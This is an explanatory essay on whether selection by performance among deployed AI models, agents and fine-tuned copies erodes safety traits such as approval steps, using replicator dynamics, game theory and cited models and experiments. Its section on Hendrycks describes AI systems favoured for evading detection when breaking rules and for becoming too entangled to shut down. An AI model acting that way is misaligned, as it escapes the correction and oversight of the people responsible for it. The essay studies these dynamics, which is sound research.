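# Does selection by performance remove safety traits from deployed AI systems?

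## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

AI developers release new versions of a model while older ones are still running, companies fine-tune copies (train them further on their own data), and the same model can run inside thousands of differently configured agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. People keep some of these systems, copy some and abandon the rest, largely according to how well they work. One worry is that this selection may remove safety features without anyone deciding to remove them.

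Suppose a company offers two versions of an invoice-processing agent, both running on the same model. One asks a person for approval before it sends money or deletes a record, and the other doesn't. People are slow to reply, so the agent that asks finishes eighty tasks in the time the other finishes a hundred. Each month a few more customers switch to the faster version, and the company builds next year's agent from the version that most customers use. After a few years, hardly any agent in use asks for approval, though customers only wanted their invoices done and the company never decided to drop the approval step.

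Put generally, the claim runs like this:

1. AI systems in use differ, and some have a safety-relevant trait that others lack.
2. Their copies and successors inherit the difference.
3. Systems that perform better gain more users and more copies.
4. The trait costs performance.
5. So systems with the trait lose ground in every round, until they have all but disappeared.

Step 5 should follow arithmetically from the other four. The argument does not require any person or AI system to be malicious, or any AI system to want to survive or even know that it has competitors.

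A *variant* is an AI system in use, such as a model version, a fine-tuned copy or an agent configuration, that differs from others in some inherited respect. A *lineage* is a variant together with the copies and successors that inherit its traits. A *safety-relevant trait* is a disposition that lowers the risk of harm, such as asking for approval, refusing dangerous requests, telling users unwelcome truths or accepting shutdown. The trait's *share*, written x, is the fraction of all use, or of all copies, that belongs to variants with the trait. A *cycle* is one round of release, adoption and replacement, the counterpart of a generation in biology.

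*Fitness* is the rate at which a variant's use or number of copies grows. Suppose use of the cautious invoice agent grows by 20% per cycle and use of the fast one by 30%. The *cost* of the trait, c, is ten percentage points per cycle. If each agent starts with half the market, *mean fitness* (the average over all variants, weighted by share) starts at 25%, five points above the cautious agent's fitness. After ten cycles, use of the cautious agent has grown about sixfold, but its share has dropped from 50% to 31%. A company that looked only at its own sales of the cautious version would see healthy growth throughout and miss the decline in share. The *replicator equation* generalizes this calculation to say that a type's share grows in proportion to its fitness minus mean fitness.

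### Lewontin's conditions

The same reasoning is familiar from biology. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations, so fitness is heritable. While all three hold, the population will change. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of Darwin's theory.

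Lewontin pointed out that these principles don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as genes. For AI systems, the channel could be a copied set of weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), a prompt that one agent takes over from another, or training data that a developer reuses. The principles don't require scarce resources either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster, and the two invoice agents are in the same situation in a growing market.

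Lewontin's 1970 wording required heritable fitness, but his 1985 version, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, required heritable variation in the traits themselves. The later wording is more useful here because an agent's successors might inherit its popularity, through the brand or the customer list, without inheriting its habit of asking for approval. *Transmission* means any change to a trait between a variant and its successor, including changes that developers make on purpose.

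The three conditions guarantee change, but its direction comes from step 4, the disadvantage. Lewontin noted that if the disadvantage does not depend on which other types are present, no stable mixture is possible and one type disappears, sometimes quickly. In the evening primrose *Oenothera*, pollen with one form of a gene outcompetes pollen with the other by 2.7 to 1, and Lewontin calculated that the losing form would become ten times rarer in about 2.3 generations. Such genes should therefore be very hard to find in nature, unless selection at another level, such as the whole plant, favors the losing form.

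### Fitness is not a test score

The word "performance" in step 3 could mislead, because it usually means a result on a test. Fitness means growth in use, and the two can differ widely.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to meet Lewontin's conditions. In each run, twenty agents, all using the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In one version of the market, an agent earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it generated. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five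 most profitable survivors.

At the start, agents used about 309 tokens per problem, so the average agent lost about 209 units a round and would have used up its opening balance of 1,000 units in the fifth round. Agents that wrote less lasted longer and left more copies. By the last round, average use had fallen to 160 tokens per problem and accuracy from 37% to 10%. The surviving prompts included phrases like "You are a silent calculator". In eight out of ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

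Payments did not depend on accuracy. Accuracy fell because the model needs to write out its working to get long multiplications right, so prompts that saved tokens also produced wrong answers. The agents could not have adapted to the payment rule, since they never learned it and got no feedback. Rewording alone does not explain the drop, because accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in a comparison without payments, where the experimenters removed and copied agents at random. With ten runs, that rise could be chance. In a market that fined wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94%.

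This is a toy model, and accuracy at arithmetic is not a safety trait. A market that pays in full for wrong answers is also unusual, though Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some real domains nobody can check the work, or nobody does. The mechanism still carries over. The variants that would have scored highest on an arithmetic test died out, because their accuracy came with something that cost money. The approval step in the invoice agent is in a similar position, since customers may object only to the wait it causes.

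A trait can also lower test scores without lowering fitness. An agent that pauses for approval will score worse on a timed benchmark, but if banks refuse to buy any agent that moves money without being asked, its use may grow faster than that of a rival that doesn't pause. In that case, the argument fails at step 4.

### From Butler to Hendrycks

The idea that machines evolve under human choice is almost as old as the *Origin of Species*. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. Butler suggested that among machines "subservience to the use of man" had played the part that natural selection plays among animals and plants, which is more or less step 3. The letter predicts that machines will end up supreme. It also offers some comfort: they will probably treat people kindly,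 because they will depend on people to build, feed and repair them. (It then calls for the destruction of every machine, in a tone that is hard to take entirely straight.)

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) traces the later history of the idea. In 1991, Farmer and Belin described early artificial life-forms as dependent on humans to reproduce, and warned that this partnership could give way to self-modifying systems beyond human control. In 2008, Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable goal-directed system may acquire incentives to preserve itself and gather resources. This is a different kind of argument because it concerns what a single system would have reason to do, and would apply even if only one existed.

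Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, published the best-known version of the population argument in 2023. The argument rests on two premises.

One claim is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Competition pushes companies and militaries to skimp on safety and hand more decisions to AI systems, so developers' intentions come to matter less than which systems spread. Hendrycks found that each of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection is easy to satisfy. Different users want different agents, which gives variation. Developers build new systems from old ones or imitate them, which gives inheritance. And people adopt some systems more than others.

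The other premise is that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. "Selfish" here is a technical term for behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, and it implies nothing about motives. Hendrycks compared an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second may behave lawfully nearly all the time, but it has more options and does better when an undetected offence would be advantageous. Similarly, if one system is easy to switch off and another is so entangled in daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance, operators will more often switch off the first, so the second is more likely to remain in use.

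Hendrycks concluded from these premises that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones. He granted that being useful, or merely seeming useful, also helps a system spread, and that unprecedented global coordination could suspend the competition.

The claim about safety traits is narrower than this. It doesn't need the second premise, since an agent that skips the approval step isn't taking anything for itself; it is enough that the step lowers performance. It does need much of the first premise, which critics have disputed. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich question how far natural selection can explain AI development, given that developers choose what to build much as breeders choose which animals to mate. The dispute was still going in July 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry sided with Hendrycks in *Reply to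 Boudry* and called for immediate regulation.

### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different objection in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He argued that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments where a formal model would have been far more useful. Evolutionary biology and economics have many such models, and Cowen asked why Hendrycks had not built one before announcing a probability of doom above 80%.

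Cowen wanted it to include two points. The first is that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they had just done in preferring GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so AI should evolve to please people, at least for some time. The second is that people can use principal-agent theory, the branch of economics about how to pay someone so that serving the payer's interests also serves their own. If AI systems shirk altogether, people may stop investing in them.

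The first of these is fair, but less reassuring than it might seem. Customers who switch to the faster invoice agent are choosing the one that pleases them. Their choice protects a safety trait only if the trait itself pleases them, which is doubtful on Hendrycks's argument.

A model followed within months, and Cowen wrote in October 2023 that "we finally have a model of some of these claims" (Marginal Revolution, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*). Ely and Szentes (2024) present the model in a paper of the same title. In their economy, machines produce output, and each machine's software determines how much of it goes into building more machines and how much into goods for people. Occasionally an error creates software that builds slightly too many machines. If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, the price of the faulty machines drops, firms use fewer of them,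 and they die out.

When buyers have only a noisy signal of how a machine performs, they struggle to tell a machine with a small fault from a sound one. The fault also gives the machine a small reproductive advantage. As the fault gets smaller, this advantage shrinks, but the market's power to penalise the machine shrinks much faster, so sufficiently small faults always survive selection and accumulate. Unless the signal is perfect, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

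Cowen thought several of the draft's assumptions were too restrictive. For example, rising production costs would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying, and as Cowen read the draft, humans could deal with a faulty machine only by detecting and destroying it.

More models have followed. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) applies replicator dynamics to a population of AI farmers who can share their output with humans or invest it in expansion, so sharing slows their growth. In Lo and Zhao's model, helping humans also reduces an AI system's own reproduction, but people can choose to restore the helpful systems after a breakdown, and helpfulness survives under some conditions.

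So Cowen's request has been met, though the models do not all reach the same conclusion. They all assume that behaviour which is good for people slows an AI system's growth. That is a reasonable way to set up the problem, but it means the models cannot show that step 4 is true of the systems people actually use.

The claim holds for those systems only if three things are true. First, variants must spread roughly as the replicator equation assumes, and the trait's disadvantage must not disappear or reverse as the mix of variants changes. Second, the trait must reduce a variant's fitness, measured in users and copies, and not just its benchmark score. Third, nobody can be restoring the trait. If the invoice company puts the approval step back into every new release, the chain breaks at step 2, even if its customers would much prefer to go without that step. This may change once they find another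 company that sells the faster agent.

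## What does replicator dynamics prove about a trait that costs performance?

A variant's share can fall while its use grows, as happened to the cautious invoice agent. The replicator equation is the standard way to calculate shares from growth rates. *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Taylor and Jonker, 1978) introduced it to study games in which successful players leave more offspring. Two of its results are easy to confuse. Mean fitness rises if every variant's fitness is constant, and a variant disappears if some alternative always outgrows it. Whether a safety trait that lowers performance survives depends on the second result.

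### From growth rates to shares

Let nᵢ stand for the number of copies of variant i in use, and fᵢ for its fitness. Then

dnᵢ/dt = fᵢ nᵢ

where dnᵢ/dt is the change in nᵢ per cycle. The share of variant i is xᵢ = nᵢ/N, where N counts the copies of all variants together. N grows at the rate of mean fitness, M = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + …, because each variant contributes to total growth in proportion to its share. The growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of the top minus that of the bottom, so the share grows at the rate fᵢ − M. Multiplying by the share itself gives the replicator equation:

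dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − M)

The cautious invoice agent has fitness 0.20 and starts with half the market, where mean fitness is 0.25, so its share initially falls at a rate of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points per cycle. This calculation treats growth as continuous. For separate rounds of release and adoption, Taylor and Jonker give another version, which multiplies the old share by (1 + fᵢ)/(1 + M) each round. The agent then drops from 50% to 48% in the first cycle and reaches 31% after nine more, matching the earlier calculation. The two versions nearly agree when growth per cycle is small.

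With only two variants, one with the safety trait and one without, the equation gets simpler. The trait's share x changes at the rate

dx/dt = −c x(1 − x)

where c is the trait's cost, the gap in fitness between the two variants. The factor x(1 − x) is largest when the market is evenly split, and close to zero when nearly everybody uses the same kind of agent.

None of this requires the agents to reproduce. Taylor and Jonker pointed out that success can also spread because individuals switch to whatever is doing well, and Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, gives a switching rule that leads to exactly the same equation. Suppose every customer now and then looks at the agent of a random other customer. If that agent does better, the customer switches with a probability proportional to the difference. A share x of customers use the cautious agent, a share 1 − x of the agents they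 look at are fast ones, and the difference is c. So customers leave the cautious agent at a rate proportional to c x(1 − x). (Some other switching rules can keep an inferior type in use indefinitely.)

The derivation assumes that the population is so large that chance averages out, which lets shares change smoothly, and that "like begets like", so a copy keeps its parent's trait (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*). A type that starts with a share of zero stays at zero, because the equation has no term for introducing new types.

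### Fisher's result about mean fitness

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher announced a "fundamental theorem of natural selection". Many readers took it to mean that mean fitness always rises, at a rate equal to the variance in fitness (the average squared distance from the mean). Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, shows when this is true. Mean fitness can change because the shares shift, and also because the fitness of each variant changes:

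dM/dt = Σ fᵢ (dxᵢ/dt) + Σ xᵢ (dfᵢ/dt)

Here Σ means "add up over all variants". If we put the replicator equation into the sum about shifting shares, that sum becomes Σ xᵢ fᵢ (fᵢ − M). Deviations from an average cancel out, so Σ xᵢ M (fᵢ − M) is zero and subtracting it makes no difference. What remains is

Σ xᵢ (fᵢ − M)²

which is the variance. If every fᵢ is constant, the other sum is zero, and mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance.

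For the two invoice agents, the variance in fitness starts at 0.05² = 0.0025, so mean fitness would initially rise by 0.25 percentage points per cycle if selection were continuous. Because selection happens in separate rounds, the variance has to be divided by the average growth factor, a correction given in both *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026). The result is 0.0025/1.25 = 0.002, so mean fitness rises from 25% to 25.2% in the first cycle.

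When each variant's fitness is constant, mean fitness is a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that never falls as the system changes. It stays the same only when all the variants still in use are equally fit. The shares can't cycle, because mean fitness would have to fall for them to return to earlier values. They change until only the fittest of the original variants remain. In the invoice market, mean fitness rises from 25% towards 30% as the approval step disappears. Mean fitness measures only how fast agents spread, so its rise doesn't show that anybody is better off.

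Fisher's result also requires faithful inheritance. Harris gives the simplest counterexample in a model of AI systems that design their own successors. In a single line of systems where each designs exactly one successor, fitness can follow any sequence, even one that falls to zero, because there are never two systems to select between.

Random changes cause a milder problem. In biology, the fittest type can lose to a less fit one if most of its offspring lack what made it fit, while its rival's offspring stay about as fit as their parent. Harris proves that mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a locked copy of itself.

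### Why a dominated variant disappears

The proof of extinction doesn't use mean fitness at all. A type is *strictly dominated* if some fixed alternative has higher fitness whatever the mix of types. Call the dominated type i and the alternative j, and look at the logarithm of the ratio of their shares. Under the replicator equation,

d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = (fᵢ − M) − (fⱼ − M) = fᵢ − fⱼ

Mean fitness cancels out of the change in the ratio xᵢ/xⱼ, and the other variants matter only through their effect on fᵢ − fⱼ. That difference is negative for every possible mix. If fitness varies continuously with the mix, the gap has a minimum size, ε, greater than zero. The log of the ratio then falls by at least ε per cycle, without limit, so the ratio goes to zero. Since xⱼ cannot exceed 1, xᵢ must also go to zero.

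Viossat (2011), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, credits this result for the replicator equation to Akin in 1980. Samuelson and Zhang extended it in 1992 to a wider family of rules in which a higher payoff always means faster growth. The proof allows the fitness of both types to change as the mix changes, and the gap between them to widen or narrow, as long as it never closes.

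The alternative can also be a fixed blend of several types. Suppose one fast agent grows by 30% in busy months and 10% in quiet ones, a second fast agent does the reverse, and the cautious agent grows by 18% every month. Each month the cautious agent outgrows one rival, so neither rival dominates it. But an equal blend of the two rivals grows by 20% every month. The log of the cautious agent's share, minus the average of the logs of its rivals' shares, therefore falls by 0.02 a month, so the cautious agent dies out.

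This extension can fail with separate rounds, because uneven growth compounds to less than steady growth with the same average. An agent growing at a steady 19.8% per round would slowly overtake two rivals that alternate between 30% and 10%. If a single variant dominates, the proof also works for separate rounds.

Sandholm notes that the argument can be repeated. Suppose the cautious agent outgrows the fast one only while fraudulent agents are common, and another type of agent dominates the fraudulent ones. The fraudulent agents vanish first. The fast agent then dominates the cautious one, so the cautious agent vanishes too.

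### How long it takes

With two variants and a constant performance penalty c, the log of the ratio of their shares is the trait's *log-odds*, ln(x/(1 − x)), which falls by exactly c per cycle. The lecture notes *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) derive the same equation for a type with a constant advantage. A share of 90% has log-odds of ln 9, or about 2.2, and a share of 1% has log-odds of ln(1/99), or about −4.6. Falling from 90% to 1% therefore means losing about 6.8 units of log-odds, which takes about 6.8/c cycles.

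| Cost per cycle (c) | Cycles from 90% to 1% | With one-month cycles | With three-month cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 340 | 28 years | 85 years |
| 0.2 | 34 | 2.8 years | 8.5 years |

If cycles are monthly, a trait that reduces growth by two percentage points per cycle would last for decades. That is a very long time in this field, and the reduction is unlikely to stay the same throughout. A trait that reduces growth by twenty points would be nearly gone within three years. The argument is therefore much more worrying for traits that slow growth a lot than for those that slow it a little, although both would eventually disappear.

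The decline is also uneven. At c = 0.2, the share takes 11 cycles to fall from 90% to 50%, another 11 to reach 10%, and 12 more to reach 1%. At c = 0.02, each stage takes ten times as long. After a year of monthly cycles, the trait's share would be 88% at c = 0.02 and 45% at c = 0.2. An observer could easily mistake the first year's loss at c = 0.02 for noise.

These figures treat growth as continuous. If growth happens in separate cycles, the log-odds of the cautious invoice agent fall by ln(1.3/1.2) = 0.08 per cycle instead of 0.10, so falling from 90% to 1% takes 85 cycles instead of 68. Lewontin's figure for the evening primrose, ln 10/ln 2.7, uses the same arithmetic.

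"Extinction" here means that the trait's share approaches zero but never reaches it. At c = 0.02, once the trait is rare, its share halves about every 35 cycles.

### When the cost shrinks

The trait's performance penalty might not stay constant, because developers may find ways to reduce it. The trait's log-odds at any time equal their starting value minus the sum of all penalties so far, so the trait dies out if that sum grows without limit and survives if it levels off.

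Suppose the approval step lowers performance by 0.2 in the first cycle and each release halves that loss. The total loss never exceeds 0.4, so a trait that starts at 90% settles at about 86%, even though it has a disadvantage in every cycle.

Harris gives a contrasting example, in which a line of systems dies out even though its disadvantage shrinks towards zero. Its rival has a constant growth factor of 1, while its own factor in generation t is t/(t + 1). Its size relative to its rival is then 1/t, which leaves it with about 1% of the population by the hundredth generation. The two lines have the same long-run average growth factor, so comparing averages wouldn't show which one survives. A developer who keeps reducing a safety trait's performance penalty may therefore still lose the trait if the penalty falls too slowly.

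A *weakly dominated* type can survive for the same reason. It never does better than the alternative and sometimes does worse, but in some mixes the two do equally well. The extinction proof fails here because it needs a gap of at least some ε > 0 in every mix.

For example, suppose the approval step lowers cautious agents' growth rate only when spam agents are flooding people with requests, and the reduction is 0.2 times the spam agents' share of the market. The market starts with 45% cautious agents, 45% fast ones and 10% spam agents. The spam agents grow more slowly than the fast ones by 0.5 per cycle, so they quickly disappear, and the cautious agents' disadvantage disappears with them. By then the cautious agents have lost only about 0.04 in log-odds relative to the fast ones, and they settle at 49% of the market even though the fast agents did better at every moment.

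(The third type is essential here. With only the two variants present, a weakly dominated type that starts below 100% still dies out, though possibly very slowly.)

### Extinction while mean fitness falls

So far the fast agent's advantage has gone together with rising mean fitness. The two come apart when agents affect one another. Suppose agents negotiate deals on behalf of their owners and meet at random. Safe agents tell the truth about what they are selling, and unsafe ones lie when it pays. The numbers below are contributions to fitness:

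| | Partner is safe | Partner is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe agent gets | 3 | 0 |
| Unsafe agent gets | 5 | 1 |

This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, the standard game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. If a share x of agents are safe, a safe agent has an average fitness of 3x, and an unsafe one has 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. The unsafe agent's advantage is 1 + x, which is always at least 1, so the unsafe type strictly dominates and the safe type dies out.

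Mean fitness is 1 + 3x − x², so it falls whenever x, the share of safe agents, falls. It is 3 when all agents are safe, 2.25 when half are, and 1 when none are.

Baez's formula shows where Fisher's result goes wrong. At x = 0.5, mean fitness would rise at a rate equal to the variance, 0.56, if each type's payoffs stayed fixed. But as liars become more common, both types meet them more often and earn less. This lowers mean fitness at a rate of 1.31, so it falls at a net rate of 0.75. Each customer who switches to a lying agent gains, but everyone else's agents, including the other liars, face one more liar.

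Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, write the change in mean fitness in the same way, as a variance plus a term for frequency dependence. They credit the geneticist Sewall Wright with first noticing that selection can reduce a population's fitness. The virus phi6 is a real example. According to *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness*, two types of phi6 that compete inside the same host cells are in a prisoner's dilemma. The defecting type is fitter when it is rare, but average fitness is lower once it has taken over.

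Biologists have argued for decades over whether this refutes Fisher. George Price showed in 1972 that Fisher had meant only the part of the change that natural selection causes directly, and had counted everything else as "deterioration of the environment". On this reading the theorem is correct, though Price was disappointed by its limited scope.

Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, thinks the narrow reading is the useful one. In the paper's example, selfish individuals always do better than their neighbours, so selfishness spreads, and average fitness drops because everyone now has more selfish neighbours. Comparing individuals within the population predicts the direction of this change correctly, while knowing only that unselfish populations do better would lead someone to predict the opposite. Baez reaches a compatible conclusion: the variance in fitness always equals the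 square of the speed, suitably defined, at which the mix of types is changing, whether or not mean fitness goes up.

Mean fitness is therefore not a Lyapunov function for the prisoner's dilemma, but the share of unsafe agents, 1 − x, is one because it never falls. With more types, the shares may not move in a steady direction. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) considers systems whose shares repeat in a cycle. Mean fitness rises and falls along the cycle, but its average over time stays the same.

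A simpler case is perhaps more relevant to AI. Suppose the approval step lowers an agent's fitness by a constant 0.02, and accidents caused by agents without the step damage the reputation of all agents equally. If no agent had the step, this damage would lower every variant's fitness by 0.10. Mean fitness would then fall by a net 0.08 as the trait disappeared, since dropping the step gains back only 0.02. But Hofbauer and Sigmund note that adding the same amount to every type's payoff has no effect on the shares, and the same is true of subtracting it. The trait still takes 340 cycles to fall from 90% to 1%, just as it would without accidents.

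Cowen suggests that people may stop investing in AI systems that shirk. If they withdraw from all agents alike, the cautious variant shrinks along with the rest and its share keeps falling. Withdrawing investment protects caution only if people withdraw more from the agents that lack it, by enough to at least offset caution's performance disadvantage.

### Partnership games

Mean fitness does keep rising in *partnership games*, even though payoffs depend on the mix of types in the population. In these games, both players in an encounter always get the same payoff. For example, two agents might work on a single job, and the company might keep or drop them as a pair.

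In such a game, a type and its partner gain the same amount from each encounter, so when a type spreads because it does well, encounters also become better, on average, for those who meet it. The sum that was negative in the prisoner's dilemma is now positive and equals the variance, so mean fitness rises at a rate of twice the variance. Sandholm uses half of mean fitness as the Lyapunov function in this case and calls it the game's *potential*.

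Partnership games matter in biology because two genes in the same organism survive or die together. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that the frequencies of gene variants follow the replicator equation for a partnership game if mating is random and each pair of variants gives its carrier a fixed chance of survival. Mean fitness then rises even though the success of each variant depends on which others are common.

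Replicator dynamics does not protect a trait that lowers performance. Suppose two safe agents earn 3 each, a mixed pair 4 each, and two unsafe agents 5 each. Against either type of opponent, an unsafe agent earns 1 more than a safe agent would. The safe type therefore dies out, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma, but here mean fitness rises from 3 to 5.

Mean fitness needn't reach the highest possible value. In one of Sandholm's examples, agents of three types earn 1, 2 or 3 when they meet their own type and nothing otherwise. No type is dominated, and almost every starting mix ends with one type taking over. If the type that earns 1 is common enough at the start, it takes over, and mean fitness rises to 1 and stops there.

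## What changes when a variant's success depends on which others are in use?

In the prisoner's dilemma, the unsafe agents' advantage varied with the mix of agents but never disappeared, so the safe agents died out. A *frequency-dependent payoff*, meaning fitness that changes with the shares of the types in use, preserves a safety trait only if the trait becomes an advantage at some mix of types.

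To see why, write g(x) for the fitness of the safe variant minus that of the unsafe one when the safe variant has share x. With two variants, the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x) g(x)

If the disadvantage is a constant c, then g(x) = −c. While both variants are in use, x(1 − x) is positive, so the share rises where g is positive and falls where g is negative.

### Three outcomes for two variants

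When agents meet at random and a fixed table sets their payoffs, g changes linearly with x. It can cross zero only once, so its signs at x = 0 and x = 1 determine the outcome. Excluding the case where both types always do equally well, Hofbauer and Sigmund list three possibilities: one type dominates, the two coexist, or the result depends on the starting mix.

| Safe variant's advantage when it is rare | Its advantage when it is common | Outcome |
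|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | The trait dies out |
| Positive | Positive | The trait takes over |
| Positive | Negative | *Coexistence*: both persist, because each does better when it is rare |
| Negative | Positive | *Bistability*: whichever type starts above a threshold share takes over |

In a real market g may be nonlinear, so it can cross zero more than once. A trait might need a 20% share before it starts to gain, and then level off at 70%. But if g is negative at every share, the trait keeps declining. Suppose the approval step puts agents at a disadvantage of 0.02, and scarcity offsets at most 0.01 of that when hardly any agents have the step. The last stage of the decline then takes about twice as long, but the trait still disappears.

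### When the trait is worth more because it is rare

After a few well-publicised disasters, customers may pay extra for an agent that asks before it sends money. Disasters are most frequent when few agents ask, so this extra demand should be strongest when cautious agents are rare. Suppose it adds b(1 − x) to their fitness, with b = 0.05, while the approval step still costs c = 0.02. The cautious agent's advantage is then

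g(x) = b(1 − x) − c

The first cautious agent in a market of fast ones outgrows them by 0.03 per cycle, while the first fast agent in a market of cautious ones outgrows them by 0.02. The two types grow equally fast when the cautious share is x = 1 − c/b = 60%, and the market moves towards that share from either side.

Where the share of cautious agents settles depends heavily on the approval step's performance penalty. At a penalty of 0.04, they would settle at 20%, and at 0.05 they would die out. The share also settles slowly, taking about 200 cycles to fall from 90% to 65%. After a year of monthly cycles, it would be 88%, about the same as without the extra demand. After ten years, it would be 72% with the extra demand and 45% without it. Someone who watched only the falling share could not tell for years whether the trait would disappear.

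The demand has to favor cautious agents in particular, so customers need to hear about failures, trace them to agents that skipped the safety step, and recognise the agents that don't skip it. A useful test would compare the growth of two agents that differ only in whether they take the step, both in markets where caution is rare and in those where it is common. If the cautious agent grows faster than the other where caution is rare, the trait can survive. A survey in which customers say they value safety would not establish that demand favors cautious agents.

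Once cautious agents have prevented most disasters, customers see less reason to pay for caution, so the share of cautious agents stops rising at 60%.

### When the trait gains from company

A shared standard works the other way round. Banks might build a quick way to answer approval requests only once many agents send them, and buyers might look for a safety certificate only once many products carry one. Each cautious agent then makes caution more rewarding for the others. With the same numbers,

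g(x) = bx − c

which is zero at x = c/b = 40%. Above that threshold the trait takes over, and below it the trait dies out. The first cautious agent gets no help at all from the standard, since nobody else is using it. Hofbauer and Sigmund call the share that a newcomer must exceed an *invasion barrier*. It is 40% for cautious agents entering a market of fast ones and 60% for fast agents entering a market of cautious ones.

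The share changes very slowly near the threshold. Two markets that start at 39% and 41% would be only about eight points apart after nearly ten years of monthly cycles, though one is heading for 0% and the other for 100%. A temporary subsidy that lifts the share from 39% to 45% would have a permanent effect, because it moves the share past the threshold. In the coexistence example, the effect would not last, because the share would drift back to 60% after the subsidy ended.

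To find out whether a standard works like this, someone would have to measure how much faster certified products grow than uncertified ones as certification spreads. Comparing countries could mislead, because a country where most products are certified may simply have a law that requires it. (Safe agents that refuse to deal with unsafe ones can also create a threshold.)

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) gives an AI example of bistability. Villagers choose between a genie that seeks their approval and a careful one that weighs the harm of each wish and sometimes refuses. At first they underrate the careful genie. They come to see its merits, and the other genie's deceptions, only when enough of their neighbours use the careful genie and talk about their wishes. The careful genie's perceived advantage therefore rises with its share of users, and above a critical level of adoption it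 very probably takes over.

The payoffs are assumed, though, including the crucial assumption that the careful genie looks worse when nobody uses it and better when everybody does. The model also has no way to reverse a takeover, so if the careful genie has the wrong idea of harm, the village is stuck with a system that makes it worse off.

### A threshold in the race to build AI

An earlier model also has a threshold, though its players are developers. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers racing for a large prize, such as dominance in some field of AI. Each one follows safety procedures or skips them, and developers tend to copy those who earn more. Skipping the procedures makes a developer faster by a factor s, but carries a probability p of a disaster that wipes out that developer's winnings.

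In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. Payoffs here are in units of the prize divided by the number of rounds. Two safe developers tie and get ½ each. A safe developer racing an unsafe one loses and gets 0. The unsafe winner finishes s times sooner and keeps the prize with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is q = s(1 − p). Two unsafe developers have an expected payoff of q/2 each.

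When safe developers are rare, their advantage is −q/2, which is negative unless disaster is certain. When they are common, it is ½ − q, which is positive only if q is below ½. With s = 1.5, unsafe development dominates while p, the risk of disaster, is below 67%. Above that the race is bistable, and safe development wins only if its starting share exceeds q/(1 − q), which is 82% at a 70% risk of disaster and 18% at a 90% risk.

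Han and colleagues compare this with what would be best for the developers as a group. For s = 1.5, the developers would all earn more by being safe once p exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 33%. But selection favours safety only once p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%, where the threshold falls to 50%. They call the range between these two values the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there. In long races, where everyday revenue matters more than the prize, the dilemma can reverse, so that safe behaviour spreads even where taking risks would raise average earnings.

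All these payoffs are assumptions too. The paper explains that a model was necessary because data about the race are hard to get. It measures social welfare by the average payoff of the racing developers, which is narrow for a technology that could hurt everybody else.

People in a laboratory did not respond to risk as such a model might suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants played a version of the race in which a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The maximum risk of losing the winnings was 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often at 60% as at 90%. The opponent mattered more. People were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also tended to make unsafe play more likely.

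The findings about opponents need repeating because they came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after their planned tests had found no effect. The researchers also set the payoffs themselves, so the experiment shows how people react to a race but doesn't show what real developers gain by cutting corners. An evolutionary model could reproduce the pattern, but in the version that fitted best, higher earnings only weakly influenced whom players copied.

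### When no type wins

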